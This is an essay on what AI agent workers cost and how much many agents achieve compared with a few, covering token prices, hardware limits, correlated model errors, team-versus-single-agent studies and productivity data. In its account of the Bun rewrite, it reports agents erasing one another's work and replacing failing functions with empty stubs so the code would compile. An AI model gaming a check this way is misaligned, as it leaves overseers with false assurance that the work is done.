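These are all prices for passing tests. AI companies can train a model for a well-known test, so a model that passes it cheaply may not do a job cheaply. Employers also don't switch to the cheapest model every few weeks. The Spanish site Xataka notes in *La Ley de Moore se queda corta* that subscribers often feel AI is getting more expensive, because their monthly allowance seems to run out sooner with each new model.

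### Why long jobs cost more than their length

According to gu-log's *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year* (2026), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord argues that the latest training methods improve models mainly by getting them to think longer, with more steps and more use of tools, and that customers must pay for the extra thinking every time. If he is right, longer and harder jobs will take a disproportionate share of spending, however cheap the easy ones become.

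Simple arithmetic supports him. An agent works in steps, and the model rereads its whole context at each one. If every step adds 1,000 tokens, a 100-step job involves reading about 5 million tokens and a 200-step job about 20 million, so doubling the length quadruples the reading. AI companies charge much less for text that a model has already processed and stored. This discount doesn't change the ratio, though summarising the context does.

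Costs are also hard to predict. Lee Soo-hwa of Seoul National University, in *AI's memory boom faces a costly reality check*, cites research in which the same model's token use on the same problem varied thirtyfold. In a Korean experiment, an agent that kept reviewing and revising its answers used 136.5 times as much chip energy as an ordinary chatbot reply. Exploring several solutions side by side took less than half that energy and raised accuracy from 67 to 82 percent. The way an agent organises its work can evidently affect the cost as much as the price of a token does.

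Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI replied to Ord that the expense doesn't last. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, newer models reach an old score with far less text. He is surely right about any fixed ability, and the studies of price support him. Someone who can wait a year for the same ability will pay a small fraction of the price. But an employer who always wants the best worker available will keep moving to newer models and longer jobs, and may never see her bill go down.

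### What an hour costs

List prices for AI models are enough to estimate an AI worker's wage. Claude Opus 5.5, which led Artificial Analysis's index of model intelligence in late September 2026, costs $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, according to Xataka.

Suppose an agent writes 35 tokens a second without stopping, or 126,000 an hour, and reads 25 tokens for each one it writes. Suppose also that 80 percent of the tokens it reads are already stored and are billed at a tenth of the normal price. Epoch AI makes much the same assumptions about coding agents.

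| | Tokens in an hour | Price per million | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 126,000 | $20 | $2.52 |
| New input | 630,000 | $4 | $2.52 |
| Stored input | 2,520,000 | $0.40 | $1.01 |
| Total | | | $6.05 |

An AI worker on one of the best models costs about $6 an hour. If it reads 128 tokens for each one it writes, it costs about $21 an hour. A worker on Kimi K2.6, which is roughly as capable as GPT-5 was in August 2025, costs about $1.50 an hour.

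Li and Bye's revenue forecast gives a rough check on the $6 figure. They calculate that if a fifth of the hardware did paid work at current prices, it would bring in $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year. Divided among a fifth of their 33 to 171 million agents, that is between $9 an hour (lowest revenue, most agents) and $92 an hour (highest revenue, fewest agents). So $6 is probably near the low end for a frontier model.

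Epoch AI assumes that a software engineer earns $50 to $100 an hour. It estimates that GPT-5 could do an hour of that work for $1 to $10, but this covers only 100,000 to a million tokens, all priced as output. If the model wrote all of those tokens and also read input in the proportions above, the same hour of work would cost $5 to $48 on Claude Opus 5.5. The AI worker would still be cheaper, but at $48 an hour only slightly cheaper than an engineer earning $50.

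The laboratory's bill depends mostly on how much its AI workers write. At Aschenbrenner's human pace, the director's two hundred workers would write 192 million tokens in four weeks, and she would pay about $9,000, including the cost of what they read. If they wrote at full speed, she would pay about $194,000 for forty hours a week, or over $800,000 if they ran around the clock. A six-person laboratory could find the first sum in its budget but would need a grant for the second. The third would be enough to hire several scientists for a year.

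Anyone who uses an AI worker must also pay somebody to check its work. If a run costs r, checking it costs k, and the worker succeeds with probability p, then each acceptable result costs (r + k)/p on average. For example, suppose a programming task would take an engineer an hour, at $75. The AI worker's run costs $6, and the engineer needs a quarter of an hour, or $18.75, to check it. An acceptable result then costs about $31 if the worker succeeds 80 percent of the time, and about $50 if it succeeds 50 percent of the time. These estimates are low because they assume that a second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first, and models often fail at the same task every time.

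If the price of running the model fell thirteenfold, the $31 would become $24 and the $50 would become $38. Most of the cost is the engineer's time, so this employer would gain far more from a model that needs less checking than from a cheaper one.

Some companies already pay on this scale. Apple reportedly allows some of its software engineers to spend up to $300 a day on tokens. At May 2026 prices, $300 bought about 5 million output tokens from Claude Opus 4.7, enough for five agents to write continuously for eight hours. An engineer on $75 an hour earns about twice that amount in the same time. An employer is unlikely to allow this much spending on a tool it thinks is useless, but the allowance doesn't show what the agents accomplish.

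### Chips, memory and power

The total computing capacity of AI chips has grown by about 3.3 times a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. The capacity to run agents has grown faster. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* measures how many agents' requests the world's chips could serve at once, which depends on memory and the connections between chips as well as on raw speed.

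*Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (iXBT, 2026) reports that the total capacity of AI chips grew 4.6-fold in the year to the second quarter of 2026. The growth came largely from one change of generation, since Nvidia's GB300 has eight times the capacity for agents of the older H200. Nvidia's next platform should improve on the GB300 by only about 2.2 times, and Epoch AI expects growth to slow. These capacities are modelled estimates, and when Epoch AI checked the estimates against a real AI model, Kimi K3, the GB300 delivered about half the predicted capacity.

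Memory is the tightest constraint for now. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) takes roughly three times as many silicon wafers as ordinary memory for the same number of bits, and newer versions take nearly four times as many. Micron, which makes HBM, expects shortages to get worse in 2027 and 2028. Agents need an unusual amount of memory because they repeatedly reread the same text. Tom's Hardware's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* reports that more than 85 percent of agents' tokens on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, came from stored prompts. Rereading takes little computation, but the text has to stay in memory between readings.

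In *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, Dylan Patel, founder of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, predicts that by 2030 the main limit will be ASML, the Dutch company that makes the machines for printing the most advanced chips. Such machines and chip factories take years to build, so money can't remove this limit quickly. Electricity gets more public attention, but Patel doesn't expect it to hold back the United States. Epoch AI estimates that the AI chips that existed in January 2026 needed over 10 gigawatts, about twice the consumption of New York City, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*.

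The leading AI companies have been able to grow easily by taking a larger share of existing chips. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20 to 30 percent of the world's AI computing power in 2025, but this source of growth will run out as their share rises. Epoch AI points out that continuing to grow at the same speed would then require construction to accelerate, when companies are already spending close to a trillion dollars a year.

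### Shortage or glut

In May 2026, Epoch AI found that the supply of tokens, for a model of fixed size, was growing 3.4-fold a year and demand about 10-fold. Its supply estimate is the calculation for Kimi K2.6 above. For demand, it assumed that the roughly 14 million software engineers who use AI daily each used as much as Meta's staff or Apple's heaviest users. That came to between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens a second.

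With 25,000 tokens of input per request, the chips of late 2025 could produce 6 billion tokens a second. If the growth rates of demand and supply held, demand would overtake supply within about five months on the high estimate of demand and about three years on the low one. With 128,000 tokens of input, the high estimate was already eight times what the chips could produce. Epoch AI concluded that a "compute crunch" was probably near and noted that Anthropic had begun to cut customers' quotas during busy hours.

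The evidence for a tenfold growth in demand is weaker than that for the growth in supply. It comes from total token counts, at Google and across all providers, which mix large models with small ones. The counts also include input, so if much of the increase comes from agents rereading text, useful work is growing more slowly than the token counts. Apple and Meta are also not typical employers of programmers. But Anthropic did ration use, and this affected the long agentic jobs that an AI worker would do.

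Five months later, Li and Bye raised the opposite worry. If the leading developers' revenue keeps growing fivefold a year, it will reach about $1 trillion by the end of 2027. At current prices, the hardware due by then would have to earn $2.6 to $5.3 trillion, even if only a fifth of it served customers. Either demand will grow even faster than it has, prices will fall, or some chips will sit idle. A glut would hurt the companies that paid for the chips but help anyone who wants to take on AI workers.

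In a shortage, the best AI workers would go to whoever could earn the most with them. A software firm would outbid a laboratory that studies resistant bacteria, and the laboratory would have to use a smaller model. This might not set the laboratory back much. In May 2026, Kimi K2.6 was 8 points behind GPT-5.5 on Epoch AI's capabilities index, where the best score has been rising by 14 points a year. A gap of that size would put the laboratory about seven months behind the firm.

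## Whether many AI workers achieve more than a few

If the laboratory's AI workers write at a human pace, the director can afford all two hundred for a month. She then has to decide how many to put on each job. She assigned thirty to work out which experiments should come first, which makes sense only if thirty AI workers plan better than three.

### The argument for numbers

The history of science suggests that many AI workers should achieve more than a few. The philosophers Singer and Garzino Demo argue in *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (2026) that deep breakthroughs usually come from groups whose members think differently, and that the same will hold for AI.

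People who think differently try different things, so one can make progress where another is stuck. Watson and Crick worked out the structure of DNA with the help of X-ray data from Rosalind Franklin, who approached the problem with other tools. A varied group is also slower to give up an unpopular idea. After an influential study in the 1950s seemed to rule out bacteria as a cause of peptic ulcers, research on the idea nearly stopped, but a few dissenters kept going and turned out to be right. A group can also be cautious and bold at once, which is very hard for one researcher.

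Singer and Garzino Demo also cite a mathematical result by Hong and Page, which shows that a varied group can be expected to outperform a group of experts on a sufficiently hard problem. Singer and Garzino Demo think AI groups will get these benefits with fewer drawbacks than human groups, because disagreement between models doesn't cause personal conflict. They call the remaining computing costs "manageable, often negligible".

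Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) argue in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* that intelligence has always grown by becoming more social. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts didn't have to understand the economy, because the system he worked in was more intelligent than he was. They expect the next leap to come from billions of people working with an even larger number of AI agents, which can already copy themselves, hand out parts of a task and combine the results.

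Their main evidence from AI is about single models. They report that reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 produce a kind of debate as they reason, in which different voices question and check each other, and that strengthening this debate improves accuracy on hard problems. This is a good reason to think disagreement helps, but it weakens the case for recruiting more workers, since one instance can apparently hold some of the debate by itself. Singer and Garzino Demo would answer that a model's internal critics all have the same gaps in their knowledge. They are right, but two hundred instances of that model would also have the same gaps.

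The network scientist Petter Holme, who calls Evans and his colleagues role models, replied to them in a blog post, *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future*. He points out that groups can also be collectively stupid, and that the returns on effort in academic science diminish as it grows. If collective intelligence and collective stupidity now roughly cancel out, adding AI agents might not help much. He doesn't claim to know that they do, and would rather researchers measured it than argued from human society. He also distrusts promises from people with a stake in the result, and Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas all work at Google.

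### Why copies are not a crowd

Suppose the director asks her planners whether an experiment will work, and each of them is right 70 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, a majority of three is right 78 percent of the time and a majority of thirty-one about 99 percent. But instances of one model had the same training, so their errors tend to be correlated, meaning that they are wrong together.

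The correlation, r, is 0 if one planner's mistakes reveal nothing about another's, and 1 if they always make the same ones. We can use it to work out how many independent planners a group is worth:

1. If each judgement has variance v, the average of n independent judgements has variance v/n. This is why larger groups are more precise.
2. If every pair of judgements has correlation r, the variance of the average rises to (v/n) × (1 + (n − 1)r).
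3. A group of independent judges would have that same variance if it had n / (1 + (n − 1)r) members. This is the effective number.

The formula is much older than AI agents. Kish used the factor in step 2 for survey samples in 1965. Clemen and Winkler (1985) showed in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* that a set of dependent sources gives as much information as a smaller number of independent ones. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) derives the formula for AI agents that vote after a debate.

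| Agents | r = 0.01 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.9 | 2.5 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| 30 | 23 | 7.7 | 3.1 | 1.9 |
| 200 | 67 | 9.6 | 3.3 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 91 | 9.9 | 3.3 | 2.0 |
| Upper limit | 100 | 10 | 3.3 | 2 |

A group's effective number of agents can't exceed 1/r, where r is the correlation between them, however large the group is. At a correlation of 0.3, a thousand agents are equivalent to about 3.3 independent ones, and thirty agents to about 3.1.

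The formula is exact only if every pair has the same correlation, and it describes the precision of an average, not how often a majority is right. *The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026) gives a case where the majority does much better than the effective number suggests. All the planners copy one shared answer 30 percent of the time and judge independently otherwise, so their correlation is 0.3. A majority of a thousand planners is right 70 percent of the time when they copy and almost always when they don't, or 91 percent of the time overall. A majority of three independent planners would be right 78 percent of the time.

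A majority can also do worse than a single planner. Suppose instead that the planners answer yes-or-no questions, and each is right 90 percent of the time on six questions out of ten and 40 percent on the other four. They are still right 70 percent of the time on average, and their correlation is still just under 0.3. But a majority vote of a thousand planners will get the six right and the other four wrong, so it will be right 60 percent of the time.

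Instances of one model are much more like this second group. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) shows that, as the number of votes grows, the accuracy of such a vote approaches the share of questions on which the model's most common answer is correct. Extra votes identify that answer more reliably, which helps only when it is correct.

### How alike different models are

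The director could instead recruit planners from several companies. This should help, but published measurements suggest it helps less than one would expect from the number of companies.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested panels of up to nine models and found an average error correlation of 0.391. The nine models were worth about 2.2 independent votes and five were worth 1.96, while adding more similar models could not raise the total above 2.6. On one test the panel beat its best member by 0.2 percentage points, but on two others it lost to the best member by 6.5 and 2.5 points. An employer who knows which model is best may therefore do better using that model alone.

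*Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) had five models judge whether software packages were relevant to cryptography. The variance in the number of yes votes per package was about three times what independent votes would have produced. This makes the correlation between the models' votes about 0.52, so the five models were equivalent to 1.6 independent ones.

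The highest figures come from forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions about future events and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. By the formula, the three models would be equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones. But these correlations overstate how similarly the models think. When a surprising event happens, all sensible forecasters will have given it too low a probability, so they err in the same direction even if they worked independently. Some questions may also have been in the models' training data.

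Jo (2026) generalises this objection in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*. Whether models agree "too much" depends on how much agreement we expect from independent models, and on which models and questions we choose. If some questions are hard, many models will get them wrong without copying each other.

Agreement between models is harder to explain away when they give the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often two models agree when both are wrong. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites findings that models from different companies choose the same wrong answers more often than expected by chance. A tempting wrong option might attract people too, but the director's planners would still recommend the same bad experiment.

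Models seem to produce similar ideas as well as similar errors. The same paper cites the study "Artificial Hivemind", which found that many models give very similar answers to open-ended requests. This matters more for the thirty planners than any result about multiple-choice questions, because the director wants experiments that her six scientists haven't thought of.

Singer and Garzino Demo propose three ways to make AI workers differ. A developer can add randomness to their output, tell them to think like different specialists, or build them from different training data and designs. They expect the third to produce the deepest differences. Most models on sale differ only slightly in this way, because developers train them on much of the same public internet text, adjust them with similar human feedback and use the same basic design. The measured correlations therefore don't rule out real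 variety among AI workers, but the director can't easily buy such variety yet.

### Three kinds of work

Whether correlated errors matter depends on the job. When two hundred AI workers each convert a different data file, the job doesn't involve combining their answers by vote. If they all misread the same date format, the mistake will appear throughout the set, but they will still finish far sooner than one worker would.

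Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with four kinds of team on six kinds of work, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Each team had the same total number of steps as an agent working alone. In some teams a coordinator handed out the work, in others the agents talked to each other, and in the simplest they worked separately and the system joined their answers.

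| Test | Work | Change in success rate with a team |
|---|---|---|
| Finance-Agent | Researching companies | +57% to +81% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Finding information on the web | −35% to +9% |
| Workbench | Office tasks | −11% to +6% |
| Terminal-Bench | Running a computer by typed commands | −19% to +2% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairing software | −15% to −2% |
| PlanCraft | Crafting objects in Minecraft | −70% to −39% |

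These are relative changes. The best finance teams raised the success rate from 35 to 63 percent, while the worst Minecraft teams cut it from 57 to 17 percent.

The financial research is easy to divide among agents. A single agent worked through news and company filings one after another and covered too little, while a team could look into different sources at the same time and then combine the results.

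Each step of crafting in Minecraft depends on the one before. To make a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved six blocks of stone into place and crafted the wall. A team gave the recipe to one agent, the inventory to a second and the crafting to a third. Only the crafting job was necessary, since every agent could see the inventory and looking up the recipe took no time. The team used up its budget on messages about the task.

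By Kim and colleagues' measure, coordination in these tests added between 58 and 515 percent to the work of a single agent, whereas Singer and Garzino Demo expect it to add a negligible amount. Kim and colleagues also found that teams tended to make results worse once a single agent succeeded more than about 45 percent of the time. If that holds, teams will become less useful for any given task as models improve. But people also give better models harder tasks, where the success rate is low again.

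Kim and colleagues write that agents working separately "amplify" errors 17.2 times, and agents under a coordinator only 4.4 times. These figures measure the extra work that coordination failures cause, while the share of tasks that ended in failure rose by a factor of only about 1.1 to 1.3. The models in the study are a year or more old, and each result on two of the tests comes from only 20 tasks.

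Many agents help most when they search for something that software can check, such as a mathematical proof or a program that has to pass tests, because only one of them needs to succeed. If each attempt has a 1 percent chance, a hundred independent attempts will find a solution 63 percent of the time, and a thousand almost always will. More attempts don't help if the agents share a blind spot that leaves them no chance of success, as may be true of the METR tasks that GPT-5 failed in every run.

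Agents that share what they find can also do better than agents that work separately. In *WybeCoder* (2026), agents write programs and prove them correct. When a team split a problem into smaller goals and shared its progress, giving that team more calls worked better than starting a second team, until the first had used about 1,200 calls. When agents worked in sequence, starting afresh was better after about 22 calls.

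Without a checker, a group of agents can sometimes find the right answer by choosing the most common one. Agents that get a long calculation wrong tend to reach different wrong answers, so the most common answer may be right even if most agents are wrong. An agent with a correct step can also show it to the others, who may be able to verify it. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) proposes examining the agents' reasoning, because adding more agents with correlated errors doesn't make a majority reliable.

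### Teams against single agents at equal cost

Many studies have reported that teams of agents reason better than one agent. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, objects that these studies often compare a team with a single quick answer from one model, although the team uses far more computing power. He re-examined nine studies. A team beat the quick answer in 123 comparisons, but in 53 of those the advantage disappeared when the single model could answer several times and take a vote among its answers. Teams were on average 4.2 percentage points less accurate than a single model that used voting or had an equal computing budget.

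In one of the nine studies, five agents that debated did better than a single agent but worse than five that voted without debating. Averaged over 14 combinations of model and test, a single agent's answer was right 67.0 percent of the time. Five agents that answered separately and voted were right 74.7 percent of the time, and this fell to 71.5 percent after they debated.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi uses a simple model to explain how debate can make a group less accurate. In each round, a wrong agent has some chance, a, of being persuaded of the right answer, and a right agent has some chance, b, of being talked out of it. The group gets worse whenever its accuracy is above a/(a + b). If a is 30 percent and b is 10 percent, that threshold is 75 percent, so a group that is 80 percent accurate will fall to 78 percent after one round. Each wrong agent is three times as likely to change its mind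 as each right one, but there are four times as many right agents.

The number of tokens a debate uses also grows quickly as agents are added, because each agent reads what all the others wrote. If an answer is as long as the question, two rounds among five agents use as many tokens as 20 separate answers. Two rounds among the director's thirty planners would use as many tokens as 495 separate answers, and two rounds among all two hundred workers would use as many as 20,300 separate answers.

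If every agent starts with the same information, their messages can't add any, though they can help the group use it better. Agents that hold different evidence have more reason to talk, but they don't necessarily do it well. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gave each agent only part of the evidence for a question with four possible answers. After a debate, the agents did worse than random guessing. The test used a single open-weight model, and a stronger one might do better.

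Other recent comparisons mostly agree. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, gave single agents and teams the same number of thinking tokens on questions that require several linked facts, and the single agents matched or beat the teams. They expect teams to become competitive when a single agent can no longer use its whole context well, which is likely on long jobs. *Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) tested a team with a planner, an executor and a checker. Even with two to three times the computing power, the team only tied with one agent, at a success rate of 73.9 percent. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) puts the burden of proof on the team when agents deal with users, which seems fair for most reasoning tasks as well.

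*Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026), however, found that debate beat repeated answers from one agent by 1.3 percentage points on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, using similar amounts of compute. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi found debate 1.5 points behind on the same test. Different models or settings could easily explain a gap this small. A "mixture of agents", in which different models answer and others combine their answers, gained 2.7 points in the first study but showed no clear advantage in his. Even the favourable results are much smaller than the improvement from using a better model.

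An employer with a fixed budget can buy one agent a lot of thinking time or many agents a little each. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) treats the choice this way, and a rough calculation shows why the best team may be small. Suppose that an agent needs sixteen times as much computing power to distinguish good plans from bad ones twice as clearly, and that the agents' errors have a correlation of 0.3. A group of n agents then judges √(effective number of independent agents) / n^0.25 times as clearly as one agent with the whole budget. Two or three agents do about 4 percent better than one, ten do 8 percent worse, and thirty do 25 percent worse. Other assumptions would give other numbers, but each new agent takes thinking time from the rest and, after the first few, adds almost no new information.

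Better organisation may change these results. *Building an Economy of AI Minds* (John, 2026) describes Economy of Minds, an artificial market that researchers at Harvard built. Between 10 and 17 agents bid for the right to take the next step in a task. Agents whose steps help to complete the task earn virtual money and get to act more often, while those that keep wasting their turns lose money and may drop out. The agents come to specialise, although nobody assigns the work.

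On a set of mathematics problems, the market's accuracy rose from 15.9 to 57 percent with practice. One agent on the same model, Llama 3.1, scored 51.9 percent, so most of the rise only brought the market's specialists level with a single agent. But the market did finish ahead, and its performance generally fell when the researchers removed parts of the design such as the auction, so the organisation seems to matter. These results are a good reason to wait for the team's planned comparison between the market and a single model with the same computing budget.

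### How 64 agents rewrote Bun

These comparisons measure how often teams succeed but not how quickly, so they leave out speed, the most obvious advantage of a large workforce. The best example of that speed so far is Bun, a program for running JavaScript with over 22 million monthly downloads. In May 2026 its creator had AI agents translate it from the programming language Zig into Rust, a language that prevents many memory errors.

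Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, describes how he did it. Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, and he thinks the job would have taken three engineers who knew the code about a year. It took him 11 days, with about 50 workflows and up to 64 instances of Claude running at once:

1. He spent three hours discussing with Claude how each pattern in Zig should look in Rust, and Claude wrote the answers up as a guide. Other instances worked out how long the program needs each piece of data in memory.
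2. He tried the method on three files.
3. The agents translated all 1,448 files. For each one, one instance wrote the Rust version, two others looked for faults in it, and another made the corrections. At the peak they wrote about 1,300 lines a minute, and none of it worked yet.
4. The compiler, which turns code into a running program, found about 16,000 errors. The workflow sorted them by section and shared them out.
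5. The agents repaired the program until it passed all of Bun's existing tests on six platforms. In two days, the number of test files with failures fell from 972 to 23.

The agents didn't coordinate well by themselves. Two minutes into the translation, they began to hide and erase one another's unfinished work, because they were all using the same version-control commands on the same copy of the code. Sumner had Claude ban those commands and divide the agents among four copies. Later, when he wanted every section to compile, the agents replaced functions that caused errors with empty ones. He changed the instructions, and the problem stopped within a few hours. For most of the 11 days, he read the agents' output and corrected the process when something went wrong.

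The job suited many agents unusually well. It came in 1,448 files, and a shared guide let the agents translate them without much discussion. Nobody had to decide what the program should do, because the old version already did it. Most importantly, Bun had a test suite with more than a million checks, written in a third language, so the same tests could check both the old and new versions. The man in charge had written the original program and knew what a good translation would look like.

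The extra agents saved Sumner time. Sixty-four instances running for 11 days could work at most about 17,000 hours, which would take a single instance nearly two years. They cost about $165,000 at list prices, or roughly $10 for each of those hours. Three engineers at $75 an hour would have cost about $450,000 for the year, although the AI cost should also include Sumner's own time.

Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025 and sells the model he used, so he isn't a neutral witness. But outsiders can check the main result. The programmer Simon Willison searched the released version of Claude Code, which runs on Bun, and found the names of 563 Rust source files inside it. Anthropic also reports that individual developers at the company used agents to translate ten code packages, each with tens or hundreds of thousands of lines, in a single month.

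The new version fixed 128 old bugs and introduced 19 known ones, which the team has since repaired. Most of the 19 came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. In one case, the agents put a necessary step inside a check that Rust leaves out of finished programs, so the step never ran. Such code passed two reviewers that ran the same model as the instance that wrote it. Correlated errors would produce this result, but the tests also missed the bugs, and human reviewers might have too.

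The director's analysis software is a similar job on a smaller scale, except that she has no test suite. She could have a few AI workers build one by running the old scripts on old data and recording the results, but a scientist would need to check which of those results were right. The experimental plan suits thirty workers much less well, because she can't test a plan without running the experiments. She would probably do better with two or three planners on different models, each with far more time to think.

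## How far extra AI workers would speed up human problem-solving

Suppose the director's AI workers do everything she asked within the month. The data are in one format, the software runs, and she has a ranked list of experiments. Her six scientists must still do those experiments in the same lab space, the bacteria grow no faster, and no hospital will use a new drug without a clinical trial. The extra workers will help patients much sooner only if their part of the work used to take up much of the total time.

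### Amdahl's law

The computer designer Gene Amdahl argued in 1967 that extra processors speed up only the part of a program that can use them. The same arithmetic applies to AI workers. If AI makes a share p of a project s times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, the project takes (1 − p) + p/s of its old time. It therefore speeds up by

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If AI does 80 percent of a project ten times faster, the project takes 28 percent of its old time (0.2 + 0.08), so it is about 3.6 times as fast. Even if AI did that 80 percent instantly, the project would be only five times as fast, because the other 20 percent would take as long as before.

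A software feature might need 40 hours of work: 6 to agree on what to build, 20 to write and test the code, 8 for a colleague to review it and 6 to release it. An AI worker that writes and tests ten times faster would cut the total to 22 hours, making the whole job 1.8 times as fast. Even if writing and testing took no time, the job would be only twice as fast. If the code from the ten-times-faster worker also took twice as long to review, perhaps because the reviewer couldn't ask the author to explain it, the total would be 30 hours and the job only 1.3 times as fast.

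AI workers would speed up a drug trial less. Suppose a trial takes 36 months: three to design, three for regulators to approve, 24 to recruit, treat and follow the patients, and six to analyse the results. AI workers that design and analyse ten times faster would shorten it to about 28 months. If they did both instantly, it would still take 27.

Amdahl's law describes how long one project takes, but a field can also gain by running more projects at once. Most of the remaining time in the drug trial is waiting, so ten trials can run at the same time if there are enough patients and money. The software feature's remaining time is mostly people's work, and a reviewer can only review one feature at a time. A thousand extra AI workers could therefore help a field more if its remaining steps are merely slow than if they all need the same few experts.

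The law also doesn't account for better choices. Roughly nine in ten drug candidates that enter human trials fail. If AI workers chose candidates so well that two in ten succeeded, each approved drug would need half as many attempts, even if no single trial got shorter. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei goes further and argues that trials are slow largely because so many drugs barely work, and that a drug with a large, obvious benefit can get through much faster. This is a good answer to the arithmetic above, but it depends on AI workers being able to tell from existing data which drugs will work. For many diseases, researchers may first have to collect the missing data from patients.

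### A company that set out to double its output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their productivity within a year by using AI. The company measured productivity by the number of pull requests each engineer completed per month. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which a colleague normally reviews before it is added to the main version.

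*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers at one company and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Active developers later each opened 2.09 times as many pull requests as in early 2025. The median pull request also grew from 35 to 61 lines, so the increase didn't come simply from splitting work into smaller pieces.

Part of the increase may have had other causes. He and colleagues therefore compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, and subtracted the change among coworkers whose use of AI stayed the same in those months. Their main estimate is a gain of 1.46 times at the level of use in April 2026. Output rose by about 12 percent when a developer first adopted the tools and kept rising as use increased.

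Even the 1.46 figure is uncertain, because developers decided for themselves when to start using AI and how much to use it, and productive people may use more of it. Two other statistical methods, designed for when people adopt at different times, put the average effect at only 14 to 18 percent, and neither result was statistically significant at the 5 percent level. He and colleagues think these methods understate a gain that grows with use. They also regard the company as close to a best case, because it paid for unlimited use of AI tools and had many new projects. The gain was about 44 percent in newer code, but only about 12 percent in code from before 2022, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

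The number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers rose 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The company coped mainly by having people review less of the code.

| Share of pull requests with | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Any review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| A person's written comment | About 39% | About 21% |
| A review by an AI system | About 19% | About 84% |

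After the company set its target, pull requests labelled as AI-written took about 20 percent longer to go from first human review to completion than comparable ones by the same developers.

It is harder to tell whether the thinner review did any harm. Developers didn't reverse a larger share of changes than before, and they didn't make unusually many repairs after AI-written changes. A sudden collapse in quality is therefore unlikely, but neither measure would catch code that works today and will be hard to change in two years.

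### From code to software that people use

A pull request is an intermediate product. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) traced the effect of AI through to published software, using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one in the same week a year earlier, when AI tools were less common. They then measured the combined effect of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that a developer watches, and agents that work alone.

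| Output | Compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

The often-quoted gain of 180 percent is the one in commits. By the time the work reached a release, the gain was 30 percent.

Demirer and colleagues explain the decline with a model in which each step combines the output of the previous step with new effort, mostly human. Its key parameter is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. At 0, extra code adds nothing without extra review, and above 1, enough code could make up for any lack of review. They estimate the elasticity at 0.25, so code is a poor substitute for the human effort that follows it.

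Suppose 1 percent more code, by itself, leads to 0.8 percent more finished software. At an elasticity of 0.25, their formula implies that unlimited code would raise output by a factor of at most (1 − 0.8)^(−1/3), or 1.71. Amdahl's law with the same 80 percent would allow a factor of five. The formula assumes that people spend no more time on the later steps than before, while Amdahl's law lets them move on to those steps as soon as the code is ready. In practice, programmers switch from writing to reviewing, so the real limit should be higher than 1.71.

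Demirer and colleagues also counted new apps in four marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's. The number of new apps has risen since mid-2025, though barely in one marketplace, but total use of new apps in the first three months after release has not risen in any of the four. A growing share of new apps doesn't get even a modest number of users. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need more time to discover them, and the data don't show which explanation is right.

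Programmers also write a great deal of software for a single firm or laboratory, and it never appears in an app store. The director's rebuilt analysis program has six users, so it would count as a failure if judged by downloads. The flat app figures are therefore better evidence about the market for apps than about the value of cheap software in general.

### Getting round the slow steps

People often have good reason to change how they do a project when one step becomes much faster, but Amdahl's law assumes that they won't. If writing code takes almost no effort, a team can build three versions of a feature and see which one users prefer, instead of spending six hours in meetings about it. A team can also take on work that was never worth anyone's time. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes over 800 repairs that Claude made in April 2026, which made one class of errors a thousand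 times rarer. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. Nobody was going to spend that long on the repairs, so without Claude they would not have been made.

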